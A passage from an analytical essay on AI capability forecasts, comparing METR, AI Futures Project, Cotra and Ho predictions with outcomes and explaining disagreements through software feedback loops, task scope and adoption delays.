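The other eight years, from 2032 to 2040, reflect both a wider target and a different view of feedback. Patel asked both debaters for the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Because they were judging the same event, the choice of tasks can't explain their disagreement. Erdil attributes it mainly to the software feedback loop.

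A forecaster's view of feedback also determines how much a wider target delays the forecast date. Lifland and colleagues see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In their forecast, widening the target from one profession to all white-collar work adds months. In the worked example, which has no feedback, widening it from software to all three families adds almost nine years.

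The AI Futures Project's revisions are consistent with this. The target was unchanged, but *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, in significant part because the group now expected less help from AI before full automation. Sarma and colleagues report a similar pattern among experts, who often reach very different conclusions even when they work in the same organisation, look at the same data and use the same definition.

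Feedback therefore explains more of the spread among these three forecasts than the task set does. But the two are hard to separate completely, because forecasters use tasks to estimate how strong the feedback is. If the acceleration at Anthropic is confined to checkable work, the case for 2027 is much weaker.

Adoption explains little of the difference between METR and the AI Futures Project, because METR's model is about what AI can automate and the AI Futures Project assumes that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Adoption matters much more when comparing these forecasts with those of economists. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they expect economic growth of only 4% to 5% a year over the next 10 to 15 years because new abilities affect the economy with long delays. Someone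 could consistently accept both the 2027 date for AI research and this growth forecast.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Sarma and colleagues note that few forecasts of general AI have reached their predicted dates. The track record therefore consists mostly of forecasts about benchmarks and other intermediate steps.

| Forecast | Made in | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's weak general AI question | February 2025 | Median date of 2026 | Still open, with a median of September 2027 |
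| METR's original trend for software | March 2025 | About 8 hours by November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on harder tasks |
| OSWorld, by Ho | May 2025 | Above 85% by the end of 2025 | 76% in October 2025, 90% by August 2026 |
| Software horizon, by Cotra | January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November, on harder tasks |
| Software horizon, by Cotra | March 2026 | More than 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November, on harder tasks |

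Exam results have led forecasters to expect too much too soon. GPT-4's high score on the mathematics exam in Metaculus's question about weakly general AI did not bring the date forward, because a system must also meet all the other requirements. The error came more from the rule for combining the tasks than from the exam forecast.

On coding, people who extended the trend were too cautious. The best model of February 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, and at seven months per doubling, the best horizon would have reached eight hours by November 2026. The actual horizon was more than three times as long. Cotra's January forecast, which allowed for some acceleration, had a range of 15 to 40 hours around its median. Within weeks it looked much too low, because of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Cotra then guessed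 that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

So far that correction looks like the larger mistake. METR's November figure is close to the January median, although the new tasks seem to give horizons only about half as long as the old ones would. Doubling 27 hours to adjust for this gives 54, which is above Cotra's original range but still far below 100. Unreleased models might do better, and the year isn't quite over. The episode shows the risk of revising a trend because of one model, especially one whose horizon was so uncertain.

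For computer use, Ho made the opposite error. The best score on OSWorld was a little over 40% in May 2025, and Ho expected it to more than double within eight months. It did, but probably several months later than that. Ho was more accurate in the same post's wider argument that models with hour-long horizons on software would still be unable to do many shorter tasks, such as writing an email that depends on last week's conversation.

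The best record for economic measures comes from *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's detailed scenario from spring 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numerical predictions with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Progress varied widely between measures. The blog Second Thoughts points out that uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, while benchmark scores and data centre construction had pushed the average up. Revenue at the leading AI company stood at 80% of the prediction and, according to a later reply on the blog, has since exceeded it.

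Forecasters thus erred in both directions on measures that all seem to be about AI's economic value. Customers were willing to pay for AI sooner than its effect on programmers' speed would suggest. However, part of the shortfall in uplift arose because the predicted path started too high. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the group lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

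Assessments of *AI 2027*'s accuracy have since depended even more on which measure is used. In August the group judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment that AI was already accelerating research by an amount the scenario had not predicted for another five months. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given this less than a 4% chance.
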